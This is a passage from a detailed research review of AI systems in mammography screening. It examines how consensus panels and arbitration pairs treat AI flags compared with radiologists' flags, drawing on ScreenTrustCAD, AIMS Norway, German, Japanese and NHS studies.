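Vara's alerts had a clearer effect. Radiologists saw an alert after calling 2,233 examinations unsuspicious, and changed their minds in 1,077 (48%). Of these, 541 led to recall, and 204 of the recalled women (38%) had cancer. The other reader might have caught some of these cancers anyway. The radiologists rejected the remaining 1,156 alerts, and only follow-up will show how many of those women had cancer. Radiologists evidently still used AI output when they saw it after making their own assessment,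 at least when they were reading alone.

### Whether AI pushes recall up or down

If seeing AI output always made radiologists more cautious, or always more relaxed, recall should move the same way wherever they use it. It doesn't. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, combined six studies and found a recall rate 0.95 times as high with AI as without it (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.12). The average hides real differences between the studies:

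| Study | Recall with AI relative to recall without it (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| US tomosynthesis practice | 0.79 (0.70–0.89) |
| Danish programme | 0.80 (0.74–0.85) |
| PRAIM, Germany | 0.97 (0.94–1.02) |
| Tomosynthesis comparison between sites | 1.00 (0.80–1.30) |
| MASAI, Sweden | 1.08 (0.99–1.17) |
| Spanish programme | 1.13 (1.02–1.26) |

Recall fell clearly in two of the six studies, rose in one and showed little or uncertain change in three. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial not counted among the six, it fell by 4% when AI replaced one reader. Ciurescu and colleagues rate the certainty of the recall evidence as very low. They suggest that whether recall rises or falls depends on the AI threshold and how programmes arbitrate disagreements, not on the algorithm. That is plausible, but the six studies can't establish it because they differ in software, threshold, reading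 method and arbitration all at once.

Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, describe screening in Córdoba, Spain, where two radiologists read each examination and either can recall the woman, with no arbitration. After the radiologists began reading with AI marks, recall rose from 5.4% to 6.1% and detection from 5.8 to 9.0 cancers per 1,000 women. Arbitration can't explain these increases, and AI may not explain all of them, because the comparison year began in March 2020, at the start of the Covid pandemic. A consensus panel might have dismissed some of the extra recalls, perhaps including some women with cancer.

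Where every recall goes through a panel, the recall rate is the share of examinations discussed multiplied by the consensus recall proportion. In PRAIM, after adjustment for differences between the groups, panels discussed 11.3% of examinations in the AI group and 11.1% in the control group. Dividing the adjusted recall rates by these shares gives consensus recall proportions of 33% and 34%, so both measures were similar in the two groups. Even a large difference in the consensus recall proportion would not prove that AI had influenced the panel, because AI-supported readers may send it different cases. To isolate the panel's response to AI, a study has to give panels the same kind of cases with and without AI output.

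### Showing AI output only at the meeting

AIMS 1, the first part of AIMS Norway, comes close to that. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health (FHI) page *AIMS Norway* and a copy of the trial's registration on the website MedPath describe the procedure. The trial randomly assigns each woman who consents to the study group or the control group. In the study group, under the rules already described, one radiologist reads examinations that Transpara scores 1 to 7, and two read those scoring 8 to 10. Examinations scoring above 9.8 go to the consensus meeting even if nobody flags them. While reading, the radiologists don't see the score or know whether a colleague is reading the same examination. They see the score and the marks on suspicious calcifications and masses only at the meeting.

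In the control group, two radiologists read every examination, and participants in the consensus meeting see no AI output. Transpara analyses these examinations too, but nobody sees the results until data collection ends.

The problem facing the panel in the study group depends on the AI score. If an examination scores 3 and its single reader flags it, the panel has one radiologist's concern, a low score and no second reading, and may dismiss the woman too quickly. If an examination scores 9.9 and both readers pass it, the panel has only the AI flag. It could recall the woman out of deference to the AI, or dismiss her because two colleagues saw nothing. FHI's page doesn't mention that an examination can reach the meeting on the AI flag alone, but the registration does.

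The 9.8 rule probably adds few cases. In MASAI, which also used Transpara, 1.2% of examinations scored above 9.8. If the Norwegian share is similar, the rule sends about 12 examinations per 1,000 to the meeting, and radiologists would have flagged many of them anyway. Norwegian meetings already discuss about 72 per 1,000.

The effect of showing AI output to the panel is easier to isolate in examinations scoring from 8 to 9.8 than across the whole study and control groups. Across the whole groups, the study group's fewer readings and its 9.8 rule also change which cases the panel sees. In the 8 to 9.8 range, two radiologists in each group read the examination without AI, and a flag from either sends it to the meeting. The main difference is that only the study group's panel sees the AI output. Because the trial assigned women to the groups at random, a difference in recall could be attributed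 largely to that output. The registered outcomes don't include this comparison, but the trial is collecting the data for it.

A second part, AIMS 2, will show radiologists the AI output at first reading as well as at the meeting, in about 40,000 women in Oslo and neighbouring Vestre Viken. Comparing its results with those of AIMS 1 won't isolate the effect of showing the output earlier, because AIMS 2 also takes place in different hospitals and uses single reading for more examinations.

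No results from AIMS Norway had appeared by early December 2026. FHI's *Status Mammografiprogrammet* (2026), slides from February, reports that AIMS 1 had recruited about 68,000 of its target of 140,000 women. FHI's *Referat Faggruppe i radiologi Mammografiprogrammet* (2026), the April minutes of the programme's radiology group, records that the trial was still expected to reach its target during the year, but that technical delays were holding up AIMS 2. BiotechHunter's copy of the registration gives 30 November 2026 as the primary completion date, but MedPath's copy schedules the main outcome, cancers found at screening, for 36 months after the start, which is November 2027. Data on interval cancers will take until late 2029.

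Norway may not run further trials of this kind. According to the same minutes, the radiology group supported dropping two planned randomised trials, AIMS 3 and AIMS 4, in favour of a study at the six remaining centres in the south-east. Software from another company, Lunit, would analyse every examination there and support the radiologists' decisions alongside independent double reading. If every panel sees the AI output, the study will have no concurrent control group to show how panels decide without it.

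## Whether panels treat AI flags differently from human flags

A consensus panel often knows whether a flag came from a colleague or from an AI system. If the panel gives AI flags less weight only because they came from AI, a programme can lose some of the benefit of an accurate system. The main evidence comes from ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm in which the same panels reviewed radiologists' flags and AI flags between April 2021 and June 2022.

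*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial in which two radiologists and an AI system, Insight MMG, each read every examination independently. Lunit, which makes Insight MMG, helped fund the trial. If any of the three readers flagged an examination, it went to a consensus discussion, where two of the hospital's 11 breast radiologists decided whether to recall the woman. They were not necessarily the two who had first read the examination.

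The panel could see the AI's score for every examination, its outline around each suspicious area and its score for each outline, so it knew whether AI had flagged the examination. It apparently also knew the first two radiologists' decisions, because the 2023 report attributes the low recall of AI-only flags partly to the panel knowing that two colleagues had found nothing.

*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (2025), by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, breaks down the panel's decisions for 54,991 women by which readers, human or AI, had flagged the examination. The last column here is the number of cancers divided by the number of flags.

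| Who flagged | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers | PPV of recall | Cancers per 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% | 1.0 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% | 0.5 |
| Two radiologists, not AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25% | 9.7 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34% | 28.3 |
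| Total | 5,489 | 1,353 | 235 | 17% | 4.3 |

The panel recalled women flagged by one radiologist three times as often as women flagged only by AI. Among the women it recalled, those flagged only by AI were more than six times as likely to have cancer.

The recalls in the five rows add up to 1,353, five more than the paper's total of 1,348. The difference is too small to matter. Even if all five extra recalls were in the AI-only row, removing them would only lower its recall proportion from 4.6% to 4.3%.

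The gap between this table and the 2023 report is bigger, as the report has 34 more cancers, 269 in total. The 2025 analysis covers 590 fewer women. Subtracting its counts from the earlier ones shows that 513 of the 590 had a flag, so they were not a random subset. The panel had recalled about 363 of the 513, and all but 12 had been flagged by at least one radiologist. These may be women who told staff about a lump, though this is a guess. A radiologist has reason to flag such women whatever the mammogram looks like, and the 2023 report mentions a planned analysis without them.

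The omission makes little difference to the comparison. The 2023 counts imply 1,898 AI-only flags, with 87 recalls and the same 19 cancers among them. Among examinations that only radiologists had flagged, the panel recalled 30% in the 2023 counts and 25% in the later ones, so the omission slightly narrowed the difference between human and AI flags.

### Why strict selection raises PPV

A panel that recalls only the most suspicious cases will have a high PPV even if it misses cancers among the rest. Suppose 1,000 flagged examinations include 20 cancers. A strict panel recalls 50 women and finds 12 cancers, a PPV of 24%. A more lenient panel recalls the same 50 women and another 100, and finds 16 cancers, a PPV of 11%. The strict panel misses four more cancers. Its PPV can't show whether it is too strict, because that depends on the additional 100 women, 4% of whom have cancer, and the strict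 panel's PPV doesn't include them.

The Stockholm panel was much stricter with AI-only flags than with radiologist-only flags, which must explain some of the difference in PPV. If it had recalled AI-only flags at the 14.2% rate it used for radiologist-only flags, it would have recalled about 267 women instead of 86. Even if none of the extra 181 women had cancer, the PPV would have been 19 out of 267, or 7%, still twice the 3.4% for radiologist-only flags.

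This is the same comparison as cancers per flag (1.0% against 0.5%), so it also depends on only 19 cancers in one group and 9 in the other. If the two kinds of flag had the same true yield, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in ten.

According to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*, the PPV for invasive cancer was 13% for AI-only flags and about 3% for radiologist-only flags, or about 11 and 8 cancers respectively (0.6 and 0.4 per 100 flags). Most of the advantage of AI-only flags therefore comes from DCIS, some of which might never have caused harm.

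However, by the 2023 counts, five of the AI-only cancers were invasive and had either grown larger than 2 cm or spread to the lymph nodes. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes a 55-year-old woman with a 9 mm invasive cancer that had reached a lymph node. Both radiologists had passed her mammogram. The AI outlined the right place in all 19 AI-only cancers, so it had not flagged these women by luck.

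### When two readers flag the same examination

The evidence that panels give AI too little weight is stronger for examinations flagged by two of the three readers (two radiologists and AI). The panel recalled 57% of the women flagged by both radiologists but not by AI, and only 39% of those flagged by AI and one radiologist. The two groups had almost the same number of examinations, but the group flagged by AI and one radiologist had 61 cancers, compared with nine in the other.

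Strict selection can't explain this difference. The two groups would have had equal yields only if the 269 women whom the panel dismissed after two radiologists' flags had included at least 52 with undiagnosed cancer, or almost one in five. The gap is also large for invasive cancer alone, with PPVs of 17.9% and 2.3%.

The table also shows that the panel recalled 14% of examinations flagged by one radiologist alone, 57% of those flagged by two radiologists, and 39% of those flagged by one radiologist and AI. Cancers per 100 flags were 0.5 with one radiologist alone, 1.4 with two radiologists, and 9.7 with one radiologist and AI. The panel's decisions therefore followed a second radiologist's opinion more closely than AI's, although an AI flag was a much better sign of cancer.

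Low AI scores also seem to have had little influence on the panel. It recalled 623 women whom only radiologists had flagged, which was 46% of all its recalls. Eighteen of these women had cancer, and the panel would have missed those cancers if it had dismissed the whole group. The other 605 recalls were not necessarily mistakes, because a lump that looks harmless on a mammogram may need an ultrasound scan before anyone can be sure.

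### What follow-up would add

The trial counted only cancers diagnosed within three months of the mammogram. The panel dismissed the flags of 1,800 women flagged only by AI and 1,595 flagged only by one radiologist, and the table omits any cancers diagnosed in these women later. If many of the 1,800 later developed cancer in the area AI had outlined, the panel was too strict, but if hardly any did, it was mostly right to dismiss those flags and the 22% PPV reflects good selection.

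Data on interval cancers would help settle this. In their 2023 report, the researchers planned to follow the women whom the panel had dismissed for 23 months, a period that ended in May 2024 for the last women screened. They still described the interval-cancer analysis as future work in their March 2025 consensus analysis, and no results had appeared by early December 2026. A December 2024 presentation that Imaging Technology News (2024) called a follow-up to the trial instead covered the hospital's first year of routine screening with AI in place of one reader.

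Even the finished analysis may not settle the question. At the Norwegian rate of about 3.9 interval cancers per 1,000 women dismissed at consensus, Stockholm would have about seven after AI-only flags and six after radiologist-only flags, enough to detect only a very large difference. Cancers found in the next screening round would add to these numbers. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a Norwegian study, applies a stricter standard, counting a high AI score as a false alarm only after two further negative screening rounds, with up to six years of follow-up.

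Meanwhile, programmes that recall different shares of AI-only flags provide an indirect check. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, followed 15,356 women at a German screening unit that added the AI system Transpara to two radiologists. As in Stockholm, any reader's flag sent the case to a panel, which could see the AI results. Subtracting the published totals from one another gives the panel's decisions by source:

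| Who flagged | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers | PPV of recall | Cancers per 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 861 | 149 (17%) | 10 | 6.7% | 1.2 |
| One or both radiologists, not AI | 1,041 | 414 (40%) | 13 | 3.1% | 1.2 |
| AI and at least one radiologist | 362 | 275 (76%) | 92 | 33% | 25.4 |

Here too the panel recalled a smaller share of AI-only flags, and those recalls had a higher PPV, but the yield per flag was the same for both sources. If the panel had recalled AI-only flags at the 40% rate and found no more cancers, the PPV of those recalls would have fallen to 2.9%, about the same as for the radiologists' flags. In this unit, the panel's stricter selection of AI-only flags is enough to explain the whole difference in PPV.

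The German panel recalled almost four times the share of AI-only flags that the Stockholm panel did, but found about the same number of cancers per 100 flags (1.2 against 1.0). Results in the Aberdeen study by de Vries and colleagues were similar to Stockholm's, with reviewers recalling 4% of the women with AI-only flags and finding 11 cancers, or 0.8 per 100 flags. If strict panels were missing a large share of the cancers among women with AI-only flags, the German panel should have found clearly more per 100 flags.

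That is mildly reassuring about Stockholm. But the comparison depends on only 10, 11 and 19 cancers, and the three programmes used different AI systems and thresholds and screened different groups of women. Stockholm invited women from the age of 40, when cancer is rarer, while the German programme starts at 50.

### Mistrust and the other explanations

According to AuntMinnie, Dembrower and colleagues conclude that the panel showed "differential reliance" on AI and on fellow radiologists, and suggest that this may hide part of AI's benefit. They also acknowledge another possibility, that AI-only flags involve signs less obvious to a radiologist. An accompanying editorial by Grimm (2025), *Radiologists Were Wrong to Mistrust the Machines*, has a much more definite title, but Grimm, a radiologist at Duke University, also wrote that longer follow-up was needed.

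Other researchers' methods assume that panels undervalue AI. The simulation study *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* left out the consensus step when choosing AI thresholds because including it "likely underestimates" what the AI system can detect. This is risky if panels were usually right when they dismissed AI flags.

In the Stockholm comparison, the other readers' opinions differ between AI flags and human flags. When AI alone flags an examination, both radiologists have passed it, but when one radiologist alone flags it, only the other radiologist and AI have passed it. A panel that gives weight to every colleague's judgement would therefore dismiss AI-only flags more often than single-radiologist flags, even if it thought AI as good as any single radiologist. It might treat a third radiologist's lone flag the same way, but the trial had no third radiologist.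 The comparison of two-reader flags has the same problem, since one radiologist has passed any examination flagged only by AI and the other radiologist, but neither has passed an examination flagged by both radiologists.

The images in AI-only cases also differ from those in human-flagged cases. Two experienced radiologists have already looked at every AI-only case and found nothing worth flagging, so the images will tend to be either harmless or hard to recognise. Panels have trouble with subtle cancers whether AI or a human flagged them. In the French experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers dismissed 13 cancers that AI had correctly marked. Most were small masses or subtle asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm.

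Many AI-only flags also have a harmless cause that a panel can recognise, as the Aberdeen reviewers did. The Stockholm panel could use medical history as well as the images. Lehnen and colleagues found no cancers among AI flags that rested only on calcifications and had a region score below 75 out of 100. A panel that learns to recognise such cases can dismiss them quickly without mistrusting AI in general. Benign causes explain a low recall rate well, but they don't explain the high yield of examinations that AI and one radiologist both flagged.

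A radiologist can also defend a flag at the meeting by pointing to a distortion and explaining why it looks new, whereas an AI system supplies an outline and a score and cannot answer objections. In the German unit, both first readers sat on the panel with a programme director. At least one of the three panel members had therefore raised any flag that came from a radiologist, but two of the three had already read the examination as normal when only the AI flagged it.

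The German panel recalled women after radiologists' flags about 2.3 times as often as after AI-only flags, compared with 5.5 times in Stockholm. If the difference arose mainly because radiologists could argue for their own flags, it should have been larger in Germany. In Stockholm, with panels drawn at random from 11 radiologists, the one who raised a flag would be present less than one time in five. The two programmes differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that advocacy isn't the main cause.

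Radiologists in the PRAIM study by Eisemann and colleagues accepted about half of the AI alerts they saw, so resistance to AI output isn't universal. Those alerts appeared in fewer than 1% of the AI group's examinations and led to the detection of about nine cancers per 100 alerts, compared with one per 100 AI-only flags in Stockholm. The yields aren't strictly comparable, because the other reader may have caught some of the PRAIM cancers, but radiologists may accept AI flags more readily when the system raises fewer, more accurate ones.

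### Testing the effect of the source

To find out whether the source itself matters, researchers have to show people the same advice under different labels. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) did this with chest X-rays in *Do as AI say*. They gave 138 radiologists and 127 other doctors eight cases each, with a written diagnosis as advice. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled it as coming from AI for some participants and from an experienced radiologist for others. The advice was accurate in six cases and inaccurate in two.

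Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they believed it came from AI, but their diagnoses were about as accurate whether it was labeled as AI or human. Wrong advice misled them under both labels, and 28% of the radiologists gave the wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong. Radiologists' stated opinions of AI may therefore be a poor guide to how they use it.

A second experiment, reported in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), found no sign of mistrust even in the ratings. All the advice was correct. Radiologists rated its quality about equally whether it was labelled as coming from AI or a human, and they were slightly more confident in their diagnoses when it was labelled as AI, by 0.32 points on a seven-point scale.

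In a mammography study by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers dismissed 13 cancers that AI had marked. Seven of these dismissals came from readings in which the researchers disclosed that AI was the first reader, and six from readings in which they concealed it. These results don't support the idea that radiologists dismiss cancers because AI marked them, but 13 cases are too few to rule out an effect.

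None of these experiments involved a panel, and the chest X-ray participants saw the advice before forming their own opinion. A direct test would use old screening mammograms with known outcomes, some flagged only by a radiologist and others only by AI. The researchers would redraw every flag as the same plain outline, without a score, and label it "radiologist" or "AI" at random. They would give the panel the woman's earlier images and say that one radiologist had judged the examination normal, which is true of both kinds of case.

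ScreenTrustCAD covers two of the four combinations of source and label. Panels knew whether each flag came from a radiologist or from AI, and they recalled 14% of the radiologists' flags and 5% of the AI flags. The experiment would add AI flags labelled as a radiologist's and radiologists' flags labelled as AI. If mistrust explained the whole gap, panels would recall about 14% of all flags labelled "radiologist" and 5% of all flags labelled "AI", whatever their true source. If the images explained it, switching the labels would not change the recall rates. A result in between would show how much each contributes.

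The experiment could also test the other explanations. Researchers could take cases that two radiologists had judged normal and tell some panels about both radiologists and others about only one, to measure how much colleagues' opinions influence the decision. They could attach a short written reason to half of the flags, whether labelled AI or human, to see whether panels discount flags that no one argues for.

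The experiment would need a manageable number of panel decisions. If the label accounts for the whole gap between 14% and 5%, about 140 decisions under each label would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If it accounts for half the gap, the experiment would need about 700 under each. At two minutes per discussion, those 1,400 decisions would take about 47 hours of meetings, which several panels could share.

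The cases would have to be mostly benign, as in real screening. With as many cancers as in the experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, panels would dismiss so few cases that a label could rarely change a decision. The mammograms would also have to be old ones, because a false label in live screening could lead a panel to dismiss a woman who has cancer.

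## Which cancers are lost when a panel overrules AI

The NHS AIMS reader study has the long follow-up that ScreenTrustCAD still lacks. Warren and colleagues had 39 months of data on each woman, long enough to include the next three-yearly British screening round. They could therefore check what happened to each woman after a dismissal and count the cancers that panels missed by overruling AI.

### How the pairs arbitrated

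The study covered 45,602 women and 8,732 arbitrations across the human and AI arms. Twenty-two readers from the two London centres reviewed the cases in changing pairs, as they would in the clinic. They did this outside working hours, and their decisions did not affect anyone's care. Only one of them had used AI before. To prepare, they watched a ten-minute video about the AI system and studied 100 examples that showed its output and the true outcome.

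Each pair first looked at the current mammogram and any mammogram from the previous round. They then saw the earlier opinions. In the human arm, these were the written comments and sketches of both original readers. In the AI arm, they were the first reader's comments and the AI system's boxes, shown together. The boxes had no scores, so the pair could not tell whether one had barely passed the threshold or passed it easily. The pair then agreed on a decision.

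After arbitration, the two arms had almost the same accuracy. Sensitivity was 48.0% with two human readers and 49.2% with AI as the second reader, and specificity was 96.5% and 96.8%, respectively. The AI arm met the study's non-inferiority test on both measures, so the researchers could rule out a drop of five percentage points or more.

That margin is generous. A five-point drop in specificity would mean about 2,240 extra false alarms, more than the human arm's total of about 1,570, and Warren and colleagues acknowledge that they could have set a narrower limit. The results are more reassuring. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity runs from −0.7 to 3.2 points, so the AI arm is unlikely to have missed more than about five extra cancers out of 723.

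Sensitivity is near 50% because the study also counted cancers found after the original screen. Of the 723 women with cancer, 352 had it found at the original screen, 136 had interval cancers and 235 had next-round cancers. The original screening therefore had a sensitivity of 49% on this measure. Many of the later cancers were probably invisible at the original screen, and some may not have existed yet.

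### What happened to the flags

Before arbitration, the AI arm had a clear lead on the later cancers. At least one of its two readers had flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers, compared with 15.4% in the human arm. After arbitration, the figures were 8.8% and 5.9%. For next-round cancers, the AI arm fell from 34.0% to 8.1% and the human arm from 12.8% to 5.5%. The counts behind these percentages are small:

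| | Human arm: flagged | Human arm: recalled | AI arm: flagged | AI arm: recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected (352) | 352 | 326 (93%) | 349 | 325 (93%) |
| Interval (136) | 21 | 8 (38%) | 44 | 12 (27%) |
| Next-round (235) | 30 | 13 (43%) | 80 | 19 (24%) |
| All (723) | 403 | 347 (86%) | 473 | 356 (75%) |

The percentages in the table are the shares of flagged cancers whose flags were upheld at arbitration. For interval and next-round cancers together, 21 of 51 flags were upheld in the human arm (41%) and 31 of 124 in the AI arm (25%). Chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 30 if the two groups were independent, but this is only a rough guide because the same women and the same first reader appear in both arms. Some gap is expected anyway, since a cancer that one person has noticed is likely to be easier for others to see.

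The AI arm therefore flagged 73 more of the later cancers than the human arm before arbitration, but recalled only ten more after it. Centre 1 accounted for nine of those ten, with 16 women with later cancers recalled in the AI arm and seven in the human arm. At centre 2, the counts were 15 and 14. The centres may differ because agreed flags skip arbitration at centre 1, so panels there could not overrule an AI flag that matched the first reader's. The numbers are too small to show that this explains the difference.

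Even the figure of ten is an upper estimate of the gain, because the study counts any recall of a woman later diagnosed with cancer as a detection. Further tests at the recall might have found nothing so long before her diagnosis.

Before arbitration, the human arm had flagged every screen-detected cancer by definition. These are the cancers found by the original screening, which required at least one of its two readers to flag the woman. The AI arm could miss cancers that only the second reader had flagged, and it missed three.

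The drop from 352 to 326 in the human arm is more informative. Given the same two opinions as the original panels, the new pairs dismissed 26 women whose cancers the original process had found. They also recalled 21 women whose cancers it had not found. Study conditions may account for some of this, since for 954 women the paperwork didn't show where the original readers had seen something. But these differences also suggest that two competent panels can disagree about many difficult cases. The ten-cancer difference between the arms is smaller than the 26-cancer drop between the original process and the human arm.

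This is why Warren and colleagues had both arms arbitrated again. Compared with the original decisions, the AI arm would have appeared to lose 27 screen-detected cancers and gain 31 found later, but compared with the new human arm, it lost one and gained ten.

### The 93 dismissed cancers

Pairs in the AI arm dismissed 117 women with cancer. AI had flagged 93 of them, and only the first reader had flagged the other 24. Of the 93, 13 had screen-detected cancers, 28 had interval cancers and 52 had next-round cancers.

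The 13 screen-detected cancers are individually the most worrying, because the original screening showed they could be found that day. They don't suggest a problem specific to AI, though, since the human arm lost twice as many screen-detected cancers. The other 80 are the cancers that AI might have helped detect earlier.

Warren and colleagues also report how often the system flagged women in each group, so we can estimate how often it was overruled in the AI arm. The first three totals below are calculated from rounded percentages.

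| Women flagged by AI | Number | Not recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected cancer | about 332 | 13 (4%) |
| Interval cancer | about 37 | 28 (76%) |
| Next-round cancer | about 68 | 52 (76%) |
| No cancer | 3,124 | 2,307 (74%) |

Arbitration kept 96% of the AI-flagged cancers that the original screening had also found, and it dismissed three-quarters of the false alarms. But it dismissed AI flags just as often for women whose cancer was diagnosed later as for women without cancer. For these later cancers, the pairs' decisions were no better than dismissing three in four AI flags at random.

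Google's public account, *How AI can improve breast cancer detection in the UK* (Matias and Shetty, 2026), says the dismissals show a need for research that builds specialists' trust in AI's ability to catch subtle cancers. But trust alone would lead to many more false alarms. If the pairs had accepted every AI flag, they would have recalled the 93 women with cancer and another 2,307 without it, or about 25 false alarms for each extra cancer. The AI arm as it stood had about four false alarms for each cancer. Its false alarms would have risen from about 1,440 to about 3,740.

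Dismissing a human flag carries a similar risk. In an abstract from *Symposium Mammographicum Conference 2021*, Williams, Deane and colleagues describe an audit in Shrewsbury and Telford of 829 discordant cases that arbitration had returned to routine screening. At the next round, 11 women (1.3%) had cancer in the same breast. In London, 52 of the 2,400 women with overruled AI flags (2.2%) had a next-round cancer. Kelly and colleagues found that the same AI system marked the correct breast in 86% of the next-round cancers it flagged, so counting only same-breast cancers would lower the London figure to about 1.9%. Cancer may be somewhat more common after an overruled AI flag than after an overruled human one, but 11 cases are too few to be sure.

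### Where AI had put its boxes

A correct flag doesn't always mean that AI had found the cancer. Specialists who took no part in the arbitration had marked the location of the cancer, or the place where it later appeared, for 84 of the 93 women:

| AI boxes | Women |
|---|---|
| On the cancer, with no other boxes | 24 |
| On the cancer, with other boxes elsewhere | 20 |
| On one of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
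| Not on the cancer | 36 |

In 36 of the 84 cases (43%), the pair saw a box around something that wasn't the cancer and rejected it. Their judgement of that spot may have been right. Recalling these women might still have helped find the cancer by luck, because further tests can cover more than the marked area.

Wrong locations, the explanation Warren and colleagues suggest, can only partly account for the pairs overruling AI in these cases. AI's box was in the right place for 57% of the dismissed cancers, compared with a little over half of all the interval and next-round cancers it flagged at the two centres. If pairs had mainly rejected wrong boxes, correct ones should have been rarer among the dismissed cancers. A correct box doesn't seem to have made pairs much less likely to dismiss a subtle cancer.

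Wrong boxes may also have led to some dismissals. The dismissed cancers had an average of 1.27 wrong boxes each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. Part of this difference is automatic, because each of the 36 women without a correct box must have had at least one wrong one. Healthy women averaged only 0.12 wrong boxes, but 93% of them had none, and those whom AI flagged averaged about 1.7. The dismissed cancers therefore had no more wrong boxes, on average, than ordinary false alarms, and in 24 cases the only box was correct, so the pair had no wrong box to distract them.

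Earlier mammograms probably mattered more. They were available for 70 of the 93 women (75%), compared with about half of all cases arbitrated in the AI arm. The pairs said the earlier images had changed their decision in 46 of those 70 cases (66%, although the paper's discussion gives 71%), compared with 60% of all AI-arm cases with earlier images. The pairs probably saw that an area marked by AI had looked the same three years before, and dismissed it. That reasoning is usually sound, but it fails for slow-growing cancers.

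Pairs of readers were somewhat or very dissatisfied with the AI assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of all AI-arm cases. We can learn little from this about why they overruled the AI, because people who have just overruled a flag will naturally say they are dissatisfied with it. In a survey after the study, 15 of 21 readers said they "somewhat trusted" the system, the second-lowest of five options. Four trusted it moderately, one very much and one not at all. Twelve called it unreliable on calcifications and 12 on cases with earlier images. Both complaints match real weaknesses, which suggests that the readers were cautious at least partly because of what they had seen the system do.

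### Whether anyone could have seen these cancers

In *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2024) described how Norwegian radiologists reviewed 120 interval cancers to which Transpara had given its highest score at the previous screen. The radiologists knew where each cancer later appeared. The software had marked the right place in 93 of them (78%), but in both views of the breast in only 26 (22%). Among screen-detected cancers with the same score, it marked both views in 79%. A radiologist who sees a mark in one view and nothing at the matching place in the other will often attribute the mark to overlapping tissue.

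The reviewers judged that only 25 of the 120 interval cancers (21%) had both a correct mark and a sign clear enough that a reader might have acted on it. In London, about nine of the 37 women (24%) with interval cancers that AI had flagged were recalled. The similar percentages may be a coincidence, because the two studies used different software and different screening intervals. But they may also mean that the London pairs were already recognising most of what people can recognise in these images.

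Mammograms taken longer before diagnosis show even less. In *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) studied 61 screen-detected cancers in women who had received a high score from at least one of two AI systems both two and four years earlier. Two years before diagnosis, each system had correctly marked the site of the later cancer in 35 of the women it had scored highly. Radiologists who knew the outcome still rated 89% of one system's correctly marked examinations, and 83% of the other's, as negative or as showing only non-specific signs.

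Panels keep more of AI's advantage when the cancers are easier to see. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for screening mammography* (2024), Nakai and colleagues tested an AI system on 278 Japanese examinations, including 90 with cancer. A junior reader and the AI system judged each examination, and a senior reader decided the 29% on which they disagreed. Compared with ordinary double reading, sensitivity rose by 7.6 percentage points and specificity fell by 3.4. According to HealthManagement.org's summary, *AI Dual Read Breast Cancer Screening*, the senior readers sided with the junior reader in 63% of disagreements, missing some cancers as a result, and with AI in 37%.

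The senior readers in the Japanese study deferred to AI hardly more than the London pairs did, yet sensitivity rose. Biopsy had confirmed every cancer in the Japanese study within 12 months of the screen, so few of them would have been the kind that the London pairs missed by overruling AI. Cancer was also present in a third of the examinations, so a senior reader who accepted an AI flag was far more likely to be right than in routine screening. In London, by contrast, 8,148 of the 8,732 arbitrations concerned women without cancer.

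### Testing the proposed remedies

Warren and colleagues suggest several changes that might stop panels from dismissing so many correct AI flags. They did not test these changes, but other studies give some idea of how each would work.

If the software used earlier images, a panel could no longer dismiss a flag because the software didn't have the previous mammogram, which is the readers' most reasonable objection. Using earlier images should also cut false alarms. In *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, two radiologists reviewed examinations that AI had scored highly in women who remained free of cancer. They rated 93% as negative when they had earlier images and 58% when they didn't.

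But comparison with earlier images can also lead readers to miss cancers. *A Review of Computer-Aided Breast Cancer Diagnosis Using Sequential Mammograms* describes an experiment in which three radiologists found an average of 40 cancers with 87% specificity from current images alone, and 37 with 96% specificity when they also had earlier ones. Timberg, Hellgren and colleagues concluded in *Investigating the effect of adding comparisons with prior mammograms* that earlier images also improve specificity in tomosynthesis but may reduce sensitivity. An article in Diagnostic Imaging reports a smaller difference in sensitivity, 67.5% with earlier images and 71.3% without, which could be due to chance. Software trained to make the same comparison may stop flagging some slow-growing cancers before a panel sees them.

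Such software already exists. MammoScreen's *The Power of Priors* says the company's product has used earlier examinations since May 2022. ScreenPoint Medical's *Transpara® Temporal Comparison* describes a version that compares up to three earlier examinations and raises sensitivity by up to 8%, according to the company's internal analysis. Neither page reports what panels do with the resulting flags. Repeating the London arbitrations with such software would be a good test because the outcomes are already known.

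Software now makes far fewer false marks than it used to. An older computer-aided detection system made 1.59 per case in an NHS study, about 13 times as many as Google's system makes on healthy women. Radiologists learned to ignore such marks, and those in a study by Freer and Ulissey rejected 97.4% of them, according to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*. The London pairs accepted a far larger share of AI flags, but this reduction in false marks didn't help them pick out the later cancers.

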